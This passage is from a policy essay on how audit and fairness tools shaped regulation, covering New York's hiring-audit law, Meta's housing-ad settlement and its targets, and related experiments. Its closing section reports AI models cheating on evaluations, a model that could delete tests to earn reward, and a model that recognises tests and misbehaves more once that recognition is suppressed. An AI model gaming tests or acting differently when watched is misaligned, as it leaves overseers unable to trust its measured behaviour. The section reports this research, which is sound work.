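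This happens because the law requires employers to measure, publish and notify, regardless of the ratio's size. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, it is a disclosure rule that might work as a weak management-based one, if employers are embarrassed enough by the number to change the tool. The store could still lose a disparate-impact case under federal employment law or the city's human rights law, but after Executive Order 14281 a federal official is unlikely to bring one.

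Critics say that such audits can make a poor tool look respectable, since a vendor can advertise an independent bias audit without mentioning that no product can fail one. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. They found that the law did not clearly define "tool" or "independent auditor", and that auditors, vendors and employers had filled the gaps themselves in ways that failed to protect applicants.

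The best argument for starting with disclosure is that a legislature can't sensibly choose a limit before it has any numbers, and that a posted ratio gives a rejected applicant evidence she could hardly get otherwise. I think this is a good argument, but it assumes that employers with bad ratios will publish them, and they have the most to lose by doing so.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Null Compliance*. In the months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, as job seekers would, for the audit reports and candidate notices the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* gives a similar count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

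The students could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no posted audit may use no hiring software, may use it in a way the rules exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Nearly all the audits the students did find reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be that even-handed, but it seems at least as likely that employers with worse results decided the law did not cover them.

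In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit's description of enforcement as "ineffective" and mentions faulty handling of complaints.

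The city had received only two complaints in two years, and when the auditors called its helpline to ask about hiring software, three-quarters of their calls never reached the right department. According to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), officials had the most trouble spotting violations when an employer disclosed nothing. Applicants have the same trouble, and someone who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain about it.

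The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city department committed to adopting most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement would probably lead to more audits, but it could not force employers to improve their ratios.

### The case against Meta

An advertiser who wants to let a flat can ask Meta to show the advertisement to adults within 20 miles, and Meta's software then chooses which of them see it. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought job advertisements aimed at the same audience and found that the software could show them to very different groups. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the advertisements were 90 per cent male for lumber jobs and 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs. Meta (2023) accepts that people's interests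 and activity can affect who sees an advertisement even when the advertiser can't target by gender, age or ZIP code.

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits to choose who saw housing ads, and that the people who saw the ads consequently differed by sex and race from those eligible to see them. ProPublica called the suit the first federal challenge to algorithmic bias under that law. The parties settled at once, so no court decided whether Meta had discriminated.

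Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Act allowed and equal to about half a minute of the company's revenue that year. It stopped using a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build a new system for delivering housing advertisements and to negotiate performance targets for it with the department. Without agreement on the targets, the settlement would have ended within months. The two sides reached agreement in January 2023, which extended the settlement to 27 June 2026.

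### The Variance Reduction System, step by step

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the system counts impressions, where one impression is one showing of an advertisement to one person.

1. The advertiser labels the advertisement as housing. Meta looks for unlabelled ones and refuses to run them.
2. Meta finds the eligible audience, meaning users who fit the advertiser's criteria and saw any advertisement on its services in the past 30 days. It works out what share of those impressions went to each sex and each racial group.
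3. Once enough people have seen the new advertisement, Meta works out each group's share of its impressions.
4. It calculates the *variance*, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares.
5. It changes the advertiser's bids to bring the shares closer together, then measures again until the campaign ends.

Suppose the figures for an invented flat look like this.

| Group | Share of eligible audience's impressions | Share of this advertisement's impressions | Difference in points |
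|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 12% | 8 |
| Hispanic | 15% | 13% | 2 |
| White | 55% | 66% | 11 |
| Other | 10% | 9% | 1 |

The differences add up to 22 points, and the variance is half of that, 11 per cent. Meta would have to move 11 of every 100 impressions from white users to other users to match the eligible audience.

The system can do that through the auction that decides which advertisement each user sees. Meta multiplies the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, adds a score for the advertisement's quality, and shows the advertisement with the highest total. Suppose the landlord bids 10, a user has a 1 per cent chance of responding, and the quality score is 0.02. The landlord's total is 0.12, which loses to a rival's 0.13. If the system raises the bid by a fifth, the total becomes 0.14 and the landlord wins. For a user with a 1.2 per cent chance of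 responding, the landlord's total would be 0.14 without any adjustment, enough to win. If the system cuts the bid by a fifth, the total falls to about 0.12 and the rival wins.

The part of the system that makes these changes doesn't receive any user's race or sex. It gets a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, and predicts whether a higher or lower bid would narrow the gap. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as using race and sex directly. That is largely true of the outcome, but courts have often considered the method too. The CFPB's complaint about balancing involved a similar problem in lending.

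### Targets and the reviewer's results

The targets come from a letter that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sent the court on behalf of both sides. Each target is the share of housing advertisements required to have a variance of no more than 10 or 5 per cent. The shares rose in three stages during 2023, and the December figures then stayed in force. The last column gives results from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that acted as outside reviewer.

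| Advertisements and limit | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | By 31 December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Over 1,000 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| **At least 300 impressions** | | | | |
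| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met all eight targets in this period, and it had met the easier ones in the first. Its narrowest margin then was 2.4 points, on race at the 5 per cent limit.

Guidehouse recalculated every result from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement and got identical answers, which confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals themselves. Meta had proposed the firm for the job and paid it, with the department's consent. To test the method more independently, Guidehouse invented a set of users and advertisements and ran them through Meta's process. It also found that the figures left out some impressions, such as those of users whose sex or area Meta didn't know, but too few to change any result.

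### Estimated race and added noise

Meta doesn't record its users' race. It estimates race from surname and area, as lenders do. But instead of adding up the probabilities, it assigns a user to a group only if the probability for that group is above 50 per cent. The loan applicant in the earlier example, with a 56 per cent chance of being Black, would count as Black. Meta would not assign a group to someone with a 45 per cent chance of being Black and a 40 per cent chance of being white. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to this cut-off but judged it reasonable.

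Meta then adds noise to the group totals under differential privacy. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) tested the effect of this noise by processing the invented advertisements with and without it. The noise raised the average variance from 5.0 to 6.7 per cent and reduced the share of advertisements within the 5 per cent limit from 54 to 33 per cent, so it tended to make Meta's record look worse than it was. It also made individual advertisements hard to judge. In 30 runs on identical data, the measured variance of one advertisement ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 per cent.

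The Justice Department accepted, in a court-supervised agreement, the same kind of noise that the Commerce Department banned from its statistics three weeks before the agreement expired. The two uses differ, since a target for thousands of advertisements can tolerate errors that would bother someone looking up their village's population.

### What the targets leave out

Imana and colleagues ran the only fully independent test of the system. They ran the same advertisement twice for 24 hours, once with a housing label, which switches the system on, and once without. They did this 36 times, at $20 per advertisement, with separate audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter list. Real housing advertisements must carry the label, so they used advertisements for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and finance.

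Without the system, variance was above 10 per cent in all 18 race tests. With it, variance was below 10 per cent in all of them and below 5 per cent in 15. Variance by sex was mostly low even without the system. The team couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so it used the average audience of the labelled advertisements as its baseline, and those advertisements were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But advertisements for golf and for hair products reached similar audiences only when the system was on, which would be hard to explain if it had no effect.

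Alongside the improvement, labelled advertisements reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12 per cent. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups compared saw the advertisement less. A settlement about access to housing can reduce access for everyone and still count as a success, because its targets compare groups and set no minimum for total reach.

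Counting impressions also leaves a loophole. If the eligible audience was half men and half women, Meta could show an ad for a flat once to each of 500 men and five times to each of 100 women, and the variance by sex would be zero.

Imana and colleagues' most striking objection is that the race target counts all the larger advertisements equally, so a campaign with a million impressions counts the same as one with 1,001. The target lets 19 per cent of these advertisements miss the 10 per cent limit. In a sample of political advertisements, which they used as a stand-in, the largest 19 per cent accounted for 79 per cent of all impressions. If Meta let only its biggest housing campaigns miss the limit, the settlement would protect a small minority of impressions.

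This is a worst case, and the team has no evidence that Meta did it. The results are slight evidence against it, since advertisements with over 1,000 impressions met the limits more often than the wider group that includes smaller ones. But the reviewer didn't check, although it could easily have reported how many impressions the failing advertisements had.

As an alternative, the team split each budget equally between four groups (Black and white men and women) and ran a separate campaign for each. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money, and it would be much easier to explain to an advertiser. But the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options that relate to race or sex. Meta would have to split the audience itself using estimated race, which is the open use of race its system was built to avoid.

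### Job and credit advertisements without a target

The settlement covered only housing. Meta voluntarily extended the system to US job and credit advertisements by October 2023, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). Meta said it would use the same framework, but it did not agree on targets for these categories with anyone.

Imana and colleagues compared the categories by running the hair product advertisement under each label. With no label, 60 to 65 per cent of its impressions went to Black users. A housing label reduced this to 43 to 44 per cent, close to the 42 per cent baseline. A job or credit label reduced it only to 55 to 60 per cent, so the voluntary version achieved a small part of the change. The test used one advertisement and three audiences, and a larger one might find a smaller difference. But the comparison is unusually clean, because the company,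 software and advertisement were the same, and the main known difference was that only housing had a legal target. The result fits the record of the browser signals, where sites also did more when a law required it.

### After 27 June 2026

Court supervision and the duty to report ended with the term. It isn't clear whether the system is still running. Austin's announcement, which Meta had updated several times in 2023, still had no notice about the end of the term in July. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded only trivial edits to Meta's rules for these advertisements between 28 June and 1 August. But those rules cover how advertisers label and target their ads, and Meta could switch off the bid adjustments without changing them.

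A numerical target with a deadline is a much stronger constraint on Meta than the possibility of a new lawsuit, in which the government would have to prove discrimination that Meta has never admitted. The current administration also does not seem to want to bring such cases. Supporters of the settlement can still say that a court order against one company should not last forever, and that the Fair Housing Act will continue to apply to Meta after the order expires, so the government could sue again.

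### Both rules on the four measures

New York's written rules introduced a duty to publish bias audit results, but the department then narrowed that duty through its definition of the software covered. The Meta settlement was far stricter, with targets that rose every four months. Those targets stopped rising in December 2023, and the agreed schedule had no later increases, although Meta was exceeding the targets by 3 to 8 points by mid-2024.

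New York's rule could cover many employers but covers very few in practice, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Meta's settlement covered only that company's housing advertisements, but Meta could not opt out of it. Enforcement differed even more. New York's inspectors found one potential violation where the Comptroller's auditors found 17. Meta had to report to a reviewer every four months, and a judge could settle disputes over the evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five such reports, all public.

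Nobody has measured whether Local Law 144 has helped any applicant get a job. Housing advertisements reached a more balanced audience under the settlement, though probably a smaller one for the same money, and it is unknown whether anyone found a home as a result. It would be easier to find out what has happened to that protection since June. Imana and colleagues ran 36 paired tests for at most $1,440 in advertising, and they didn't need Meta's permission.

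## Why some rules weakened and others tightened

Meta's targets and New York's hiring audits use much the same arithmetic, but Meta's targets changed who saw housing advertisements, while New York's audits seem to have changed very little. The tool alone therefore can't explain what happens to a rule. The table compares the six cases. Hiring and housing have separate rows because different rules governed them. The middle columns show which way each of the four measures has moved since the tool appeared.

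| Case | Duty before the tool | Relation | Text | Coverage | Enforcement | Protection | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health records | No general federal rule | Exemption | Stricter, then static | Wider, but not for de-identified records | Weak once a file is released | Better, now probably eroding | In force, with a list from 2000 |
| Browser signals, California | None | Voluntary, then incorporation | Stricter | Narrower since 2023 | Stricter | Better, though many sites ignore the signal | Browser makers must supply a signal from January 2027 |
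| US census | Confidentiality | Compliance method, then prohibition | Same duty, fewer lawful methods | Same | Harder for outsiders to check | Too early to judge | Ban in force |
| EU data protection | Data protection law | Compliance method, or exemption if the data are anonymous for the holder | Same | Slightly narrower | Probably weaker against recipients | Not measured | Council has a position, Parliament doesn't |
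| US lending | Effects test | Compliance method | Weaker since 2026 | Narrower since 2026 | Stricter until January 2025, then weaker | Not measured | New rule in force, two lawsuits |
| Hiring software, New York City | General discrimination law | Incorporation | Stricter, then narrowed | Few employers in practice | Weak | Not measured | In force, with promises of better enforcement |
| Meta's housing advertisements | Fair Housing Act | Incorporation | Stricter until June 2026 | One company | Strict until June 2026 | More balanced audience, fewer people reached | Settlement over |

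No case in the table shows a tool lastingly replacing regulation. Opponents of a web privacy law cited P3P, but it probably didn't decide the outcome. A hand-picked sample would tend to miss successful substitutions, because when lawmakers drop a bill in favour of a tool, there is no rule to study.

Five explanations for the differences seem plausible. With only seven rows, some combination of the five would fit almost any pattern, so cases that contradict an explanation are more useful than cases that fit it.

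### Whether a binding duty already existed

A company under no legal duty can drop a tool as soon as it becomes inconvenient, so one would expect tools to do more good where the law already requires a result. Browser signals support this, since sites largely ignored Do Not Track but complied more with a nearly identical signal that California had made binding.

Lending doesn't fit the explanation. The effects test had applied to lenders for decades when fairness software arrived, yet it is the only duty in the table whose text is now weaker than before the software existed. Health records are an exception in the opposite direction, because HHS wrote a demanding rule where there had been no general federal duty to protect them.

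A duty tends to survive if it is in the statute itself. The census confidentiality law survived the ban on statistical noise, and the Fair Housing Act outlived Meta's settlement. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention effects, so the CFPB could delete the effects test by amending a regulation. But HIPAA's list of identifiers is also only in a regulation, and it has lasted since 2000. Perhaps a regulation can last for decades if nobody with influence wants to remove it.

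### Whether a regulator could measure the result

Coglianese and Lazer expect rules about results to work where government can measure the results easily. Meta's settlement supports this, since the company had eight numerical targets and an outside reviewer, and it met all eight. California's investigators can likewise send a browser signal to a site and check how it responds. New York's audits show that a measurement also needs a limit, because an employer there can publish a very poor ratio and keep using the tool.

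However, being able to measure unfairness did not protect a rule from repeal. The CFPB deleted the effects test even though its examiners could measure gaps in approval rates and build fairer models themselves.

The census is even harder to explain this way. Differential privacy came with a public ε, the most exact measure in any of the cases, and the Commerce Department banned the method. Publishing ε may even have hurt differential privacy by giving critics a number to attack, which the secret swapping rate did not. Measurable results seem to help officials enforce a rule but not to make the rule last longer.

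### Who controlled the tool

We might expect a company that runs its own privacy or fairness tool to set it up to suit itself. New York employers do something like this when they decide that the audit law doesn't cover their software, and some websites did it when they sent Internet Explorer false P3P policies.

But Meta also built and ran its own tool, and it supplied the totals that the reviewer checked. Independent tests by Imana and colleagues still found much smaller differences between audiences when the tool was on. Numerical targets and outside testing apparently made up for the company's control of the tool.

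The Census Bureau is a counterexample in the opposite direction. Control matters mainly because it determines who can switch a tool off. The bureau is a public body that ran its own tool to meet a legal duty, which made the tool easier to remove because the secretary only had to sign an order. To stop people from using an ad blocker, a government would need to pass a law and then identify the users. The debiasing software that CFPB examiners used was just as vulnerable to a change of director as the Census Bureau's tool was to the secretary's order.

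### Whether someone powerful lost by it

Opposition from powerful groups explains more of the outcomes in the table than any other factor listed. Advertisers lose money when people refuse tracking, and they resisted both Do Not Track and the EU's proposed signal. American mapmakers have a reason to attack noisy census figures, while British and Australian mapmakers don't. HIPAA's list suits hospitals, researchers and data buyers, and the patients it may harm rarely know that anyone has shared their records.

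California is an exception to this pattern. The same advertising industry faced a binding signal there, but the law has since become stricter, probably because Californians can legislate by ballot. An initiative bypasses the legislative committees, where industry lobbyists are good at stopping bills. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, gathered enough signatures to put a privacy initiative to the voters, and the legislature passed the CCPA in return for his withdrawing it. Voters then directly approved the 2020 amendment, which lets the legislature change the law only in ways that further its purpose.

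This explanation is also too easy to apply in hindsight, because nearly every rule burdens somebody. It is convincing only where those burdened had objected publicly before the rule changed. That happened in lending, where the industry had attacked the CFPB's estimates of race since the Ally case. But lenders didn't all want the same thing, and several asked the CFPB to confirm that they could go on testing.

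### Whether the law named the tool or left the choice open

HIPAA's Safe Harbor prescribes one technique, removing a fixed list of identifiers. The technique has become outdated, but the list hasn't changed. The old lending rule named no tool, so examiners could expect more as software improved, but those expectations could also disappear when the effects test was removed. Judging from these two cases alone, naming a tool keeps a rule from changing, while leaving the choice open lets the rule tighten over time but makes the tightening easy to reverse.

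California is an exception here too. Its regulations require sites to obey a browser signal, and the state has since required sites to confirm that they have obeyed it and browser makers to provide the setting that sends it. One difference from HIPAA is that California has an agency devoted to privacy, which revises its regulations often. HHS could have updated HIPAA's identifier list in the same way, but it has many other responsibilities. European data protection does not fit the other half of the explanation, because Articles 25 and 32 of the GDPR leave the choice of tool open, yet there is no good evidence that they have become more demanding in practice.

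Naming a tool in a law matters most when the tool is weak. New York wrote a specific measurement into its law, so the law produced that measurement, with its weaknesses.

### The change of US government in 2025

A table drawn up on 19 January 2025 would have shown no rule with a weaker text than before its tool appeared. The CFPB had published its strongest statement on fairer models two days earlier, Meta was beating its targets, and the Census Bureau could still add noise. Both federal reversals, in lending and in the census, came after the change of administration. Meta's settlement ended in June 2026 because the two sides had set that date in January 2023, although a different Justice Department might have tried to extend or replace it.

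Rules that Washington did not control kept changing independently. California strengthened its browser signal, and New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rules. The European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR in the same month that the CFPB proposed its lending rule, so the pressure to deregulate wasn't only American. The EU member states rejected the narrower definition of personal data but also dropped the browser signal, which suggests that they were responding more to particular lobbies and worries than to a general wish for lighter rules.

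The tools played very different roles in the two American reversals, and fairness software played almost none in the lending one. The CFPB didn't cite it as a reason for deleting the effects test, and would probably have deleted the test even if no such software had existed.

In the census, by contrast, the order banned the tool itself. The stated reason was a real side effect, the error that noise adds to published figures, which critics had complained about since 2019. The bureau chose differential privacy in 2018, during President Trump's first term, and his administration let it go ahead, so party alone doesn't explain the ban either. Most likely, the method's weaknesses led to the complaints, and the change of government in 2025 brought in officials willing to act on them.

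### Whether voluntary measures reduce demand for law

None of these comparisons can show whether people want a law less once a tool exists, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the 2000s without P3P. An experiment can come closer by telling only some people about a voluntary measure. The available experiments concern the environment rather than privacy or fairness, so they apply to the six cases only by analogy.

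In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) surveyed three groups that often press for environmental rules: voters, activists reached through the bird conservation group Audubon, and government officials. They asked people how strongly they supported a strict law, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. The programmes differed in depth (for example, containers with 70 or 30 per cent recycled content) and in breadth (all the companies in the industry or only half).

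Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on the strict law, and the number of companies taking part mattered more than how much each one committed to. In simulations based on the results (Malhotra 2019), supporters of regulation came out ahead in 68 per cent of cases if companies did nothing, 16 per cent if every company made the shallow commitment, and 4 per cent if every company made the deep one. In their 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined. The published version makes a slightly weaker claim, that the effect was strongest when all of them joined.

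If this is right, an industry that cares only about avoiding a law should get all its companies to promise something easy. The Do Not Track pledge of 2012 came close to this. A coalition of trade groups made a promise that advertisers had defined narrowly enough to be easy to keep.

The simulated percentages exaggerate the change in opinion, though. If a side needs a majority to win, a fall in support from 51 to 49 per cent turns a victory into a defeat, so a small shift can change the result of many contests. The researchers also asked the same people the same question twice, which may have hinted at the answer they were looking for.

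Other experiments point the opposite way. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They found that announcing a company's change of practice can raise public support for a law requiring the practice, though the effect depends on the reader's politics. Support may rise because a company's decision draws attention to a problem that people had not thought needed a law.

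The two results may be compatible, because Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws far stricter than the voluntary programme, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make everyone do what the company had already done. A voluntary tool could therefore increase support for writing that tool into law and reduce support for a stricter law. California fits this reasonably well, since it made an existing browser signal compulsory but still lets companies track people by default.

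The largest test of whether companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) efforts reduce support for regulation found little evidence that they do. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, using companies' real campaigns. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste, and some also learned that the company supported or opposed a law on returnable bottles. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. They improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morality but did not make the company more persuasive for or against the law.

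The team designed the second experiment to give voluntary action a strong chance of affecting support for regulation. They chose an obscure issue, insecticides that harm bees, on which Malhotra and colleagues had found their biggest effect, and participants read about Walmart's efforts with an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100. Two opposing effects seem to have nearly cancelled out. Participants thought Walmart was less likely to fight a law, which was associated with more support for regulation, but they also thought the problem was already on its way to being fixed, which was associated with less support.

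Kim and colleagues also repeated Malhotra and colleagues' experiment with the whole industry taking part. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points, a marginally significant drop. Hajin Kim had been a research assistant on the original experiment, so she presumably knew how it worked.

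The newer result, from Kim and colleagues, is the better guide to public opinion because the sample was large and the team published its plan in advance. But they tested only members of the public and did not try to repeat Malhotra and colleagues' finding of an effect among activists and officials. In the six cases, officials made nearly all the decisions, and voters had a direct say only in California. It is much less certain whether a tool can lead legislators or regulators to drop a rule than whether it can change public opinion.

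In a related experiment, Kolcava (2022), *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 Swiss citizens about plastic packaging or car emissions. One group read a neutral text, another read about the industry's voluntary measures, and another read the same description followed by an accusation of greenwashing (exaggerating how green a company is). Kolcava theorizes that voluntary action makes a further law seem less useful and more expensive, so exposing the action as empty should raise demand for the law again.

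The accusation made people think less of the companies' efforts, but it only modestly increased support for regulation. People on the political right, whose earlier views the accusation contradicted most, were the most likely to change their minds. Kolcava concludes that organised petitions and campaigns do more to hold companies to account than broad shifts in opinion do.

The privacy cases fit that conclusion. Leon's team exposed the faulty P3P policies in 2010, and hardly anything happened. Sweeney matched the governor to his hospital record, and that did change the law, because HHS was writing a rule at the time and could apply the lesson to it.

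### Restraint under threat of a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains when a company would rather restrain itself than wait for a law. In the paper, consumers who want a law have to spend time and money organising to get it, so a company can avoid the law by doing just enough to make organising not worth the trouble.

The factory in the earlier example emits 100 kilograms of soot a day. Suppose the residents value each kilogram removed at $1,000, and a $30,000 campaign would secure a legal limit of 20 kilograms. The limit would be worth $80,000 to them, or $50,000 after the cost of the campaign, so they would campaign. If the owner first fits a filter that cuts emissions to 49 kilograms, the limit would remove only another 29 kilograms, worth $29,000. That is less than the campaign would cost, so they would not campaign.

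The owner avoids cutting the last 29 kilograms, which are usually the most expensive to cut. The residents get cleaner air worth $51,000 without paying for a campaign. That is slightly more than the law would have left them with, so both sides gain in this example.

The result depends on how easily the residents can organise. If a conservation group with a mailing list reduces the cost of a campaign to $10,000, the owner has to cut emissions to 29 kilograms. If a campaign would cost $90,000, it isn't worth running, and the owner doesn't have to cut emissions. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence for this in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and companies reduced their releases more when membership went up.

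The example depends on the owner being unable to quietly remove the filter after the residents go home. Equipment is expensive to remove, but a promise to respect a browser setting is easy to break. After the Do Not Track pledge, Congress passed no privacy law and the industry largely ignored the signal.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company, activists and a regulator, each of whom can delay acting. The company can restrain itself or hold out, activists can start or stop a boycott, and the regulator can step in at some administrative cost. The regulator avoids that cost if the company restrains itself first, so it has a reason to wait, and the possibility of self-regulation therefore delays action.

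Who gains from self-regulation depends on whether a regulator is active. When there is no active regulator, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which benefits the activists. When there is one, they do so to prevent a public rule, which benefits the companies and harms the activists. The model predicts more self-regulation and activism in the United States and more public regulation in Europe.

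The web fits this prediction quite closely. American companies responded to the threat of a law with P3P and Do Not Track, while the EU passed a consent rule. The delay was also long, with more than twenty years between the FTC's request for a law and California's binding signal. Meta's voluntary extension of its housing system to job and credit advertisements also looks like restraint under threat, though shallow, since it achieved only a small part of what the legal targets did for housing.

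The models explain little about the other cases. In health records, the census and European data protection, public bodies were acting under existing duties or writing new ones, and no company was offering a tool to prevent a law.

Lending even moved in the opposite direction. Dana and Nadler mention research on regulators who demand more from companies that have shown they can do more. The CFPB's examiners did roughly that to the whole industry once free software could find fairer models. A lender might reasonably conclude that it is safer not to find out whether a fairer model exists.

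### Compliance on paper

Companies can also weaken a rule after it has passed. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described this in American employment law. Congress banned discrimination but said little about what an employer had to do. Employers responded with written policies, training and complaints procedures, which personnel managers spread from one company to the next as signs of compliance. Judges then began to treat a complaints procedure as evidence that an employer had been fair, often without asking whether the procedure worked. Edelman and colleagues read 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such arrangements.

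Ari Waldman, a law professor, argues that the same thing is happening to privacy law. Its duties are often vague, and companies respond by appointing privacy officers, writing impact assessments and using software that produces records for inspectors. The people who do this work tend to treat privacy as a legal risk to the company, so a product can have complete paperwork and still expose its users. If both accounts are right, a rule's text will stay the same or even grow while people get less protection than it promises.

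New York's hiring law fits best, because it requires only an audit and a vendor can advertise having had one. The copied P3P policies are an even purer example, since their only purpose was to get a cookie past the browser. Safe Harbor differs, despite its similarity, because HHS chose its list openly and knew that some risk would remain. No merely symbolic requirement therefore entered the law through the courts.

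In several cases, though, officials did not accept the appearance of compliance. California fined Healthline because its cookie banner didn't work as described. The CFPB's examiners built their own models rather than read the lenders' documentation. In the SRB case, the Court of Justice asked whether Deloitte could really identify anyone, and did not treat the coding as decisive. Edelman's evidence concerns judges, and American judges hardly feature in these cases. The two census suits from Florida failed without a ruling on the noise, and Meta settled, as did the companies that California pursued.

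Meta has been through both kinds of supervision. A settlement with the FTC that became final in 2012 required the company, then called Facebook, to hire an outside assessor of its privacy programme every two years. The assessor judged the controls effective for the period from February 2015 to February 2017, although Facebook had learned in December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. Meta also paid the reviewer under the housing settlement a decade later, but that reviewer had to report how many advertisements reached a balanced audience, and the Justice Department had already agreed what number would count as a failure.

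## What the record predicts for AI alignment techniques

The Justice Department could hold Meta to a numerical target because comparing two audiences takes only arithmetic. No regulator has a similar measure of whether an AI system does what people want. An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, or for checking that it does. Developers need these techniques because they train an AI model on examples instead of writing out its behaviour, so the model can learn something they didn't intend. If a model earns a reward whenever its code passes the tests, it may learn to delete the tests.

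### Training, testing and inspection

Some developers write down the principles they want a model to follow and train it on them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on invented documents that discussed such principles, then on the usual examples of good behaviour. Models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the principles in the documents. Suppose two models learn to refuse to help bribe an official, one from documents that stress obeying the law and the other from documents that stress harm to the public. If a journalist then asks for help publishing a secret report about a poisoned well, the first model might refuse and the second might help.

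Evaluators also set tasks with explicit rules and count how often a model breaks them. In cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model has to find a string of text hidden in a simulated computer system, using only the permitted methods. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in one study tried to get round the rules, and GPT-5.4 cheated at a rate of 14.1 per cent. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

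Researchers can also inspect a model's internal calculations for patterns linked to a particular idea, such as "this is a test". *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on this kind of research, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

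Training is like the factory's filter because it changes what the model produces. Testing and inspection are more like the gauge, which doesn't reduce soot by itself but lets the owner and the council see whether the filter works.

### Scores without an agreed scale

The ε of differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn, and anyone with the approval figures can recalculate an impact ratio. A cheating rate, however, depends on which tasks the evaluators chose and how they spotted cheating. GPT-5.4's rate of 14.1 per cent comes from cybersecurity tasks, and the model might cheat more or less often when asked to write a report. Suppose three models cheat in 1, 4 and 60 per cent of runs on the same 25 tasks. The gap between 1 and 60 per cent almost certainly reflects a real difference between the models, but the gap between 1 and 4 per cent might shrink or reverse with another 25 tasks.

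NIST, the US standards agency, cautioned that its cheating counts cover only what its detection tool caught and are not an absolute claim about any model. It has also called for evaluators to standardise how they find and prevent cheating. Developers use their own measures. In one project, Anthropic measured the "percentage of safety gap closed" on three to five benchmarks for each kind of failure. If training raises a model's score from 60 to 80 out of 100, it has closed half the gap, but a different set of benchmarks could give a different percentage for the same model.

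Rare failures are hard to measure. If a model never cheats in 1,000 test runs, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would cheat 3,000 times a day. The 0.3 per cent limit holds only if the real tasks resemble the test.

### Results that fail to carry over

Training a model on cases like those in a test can reduce bad behaviour on the test without reducing it elsewhere. When Anthropic did this with one of its tests for misbehaviour, the measured rate fell, but separate audits showed no improvement. Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Training on documents about the model's principles, stories of AIs behaving admirably and conversations about ethical dilemmas carried over better to other situations.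 Showing the model examples of good behaviour was often not enough, and the best methods also used other techniques, such as teaching it to explain why some actions were better than others.

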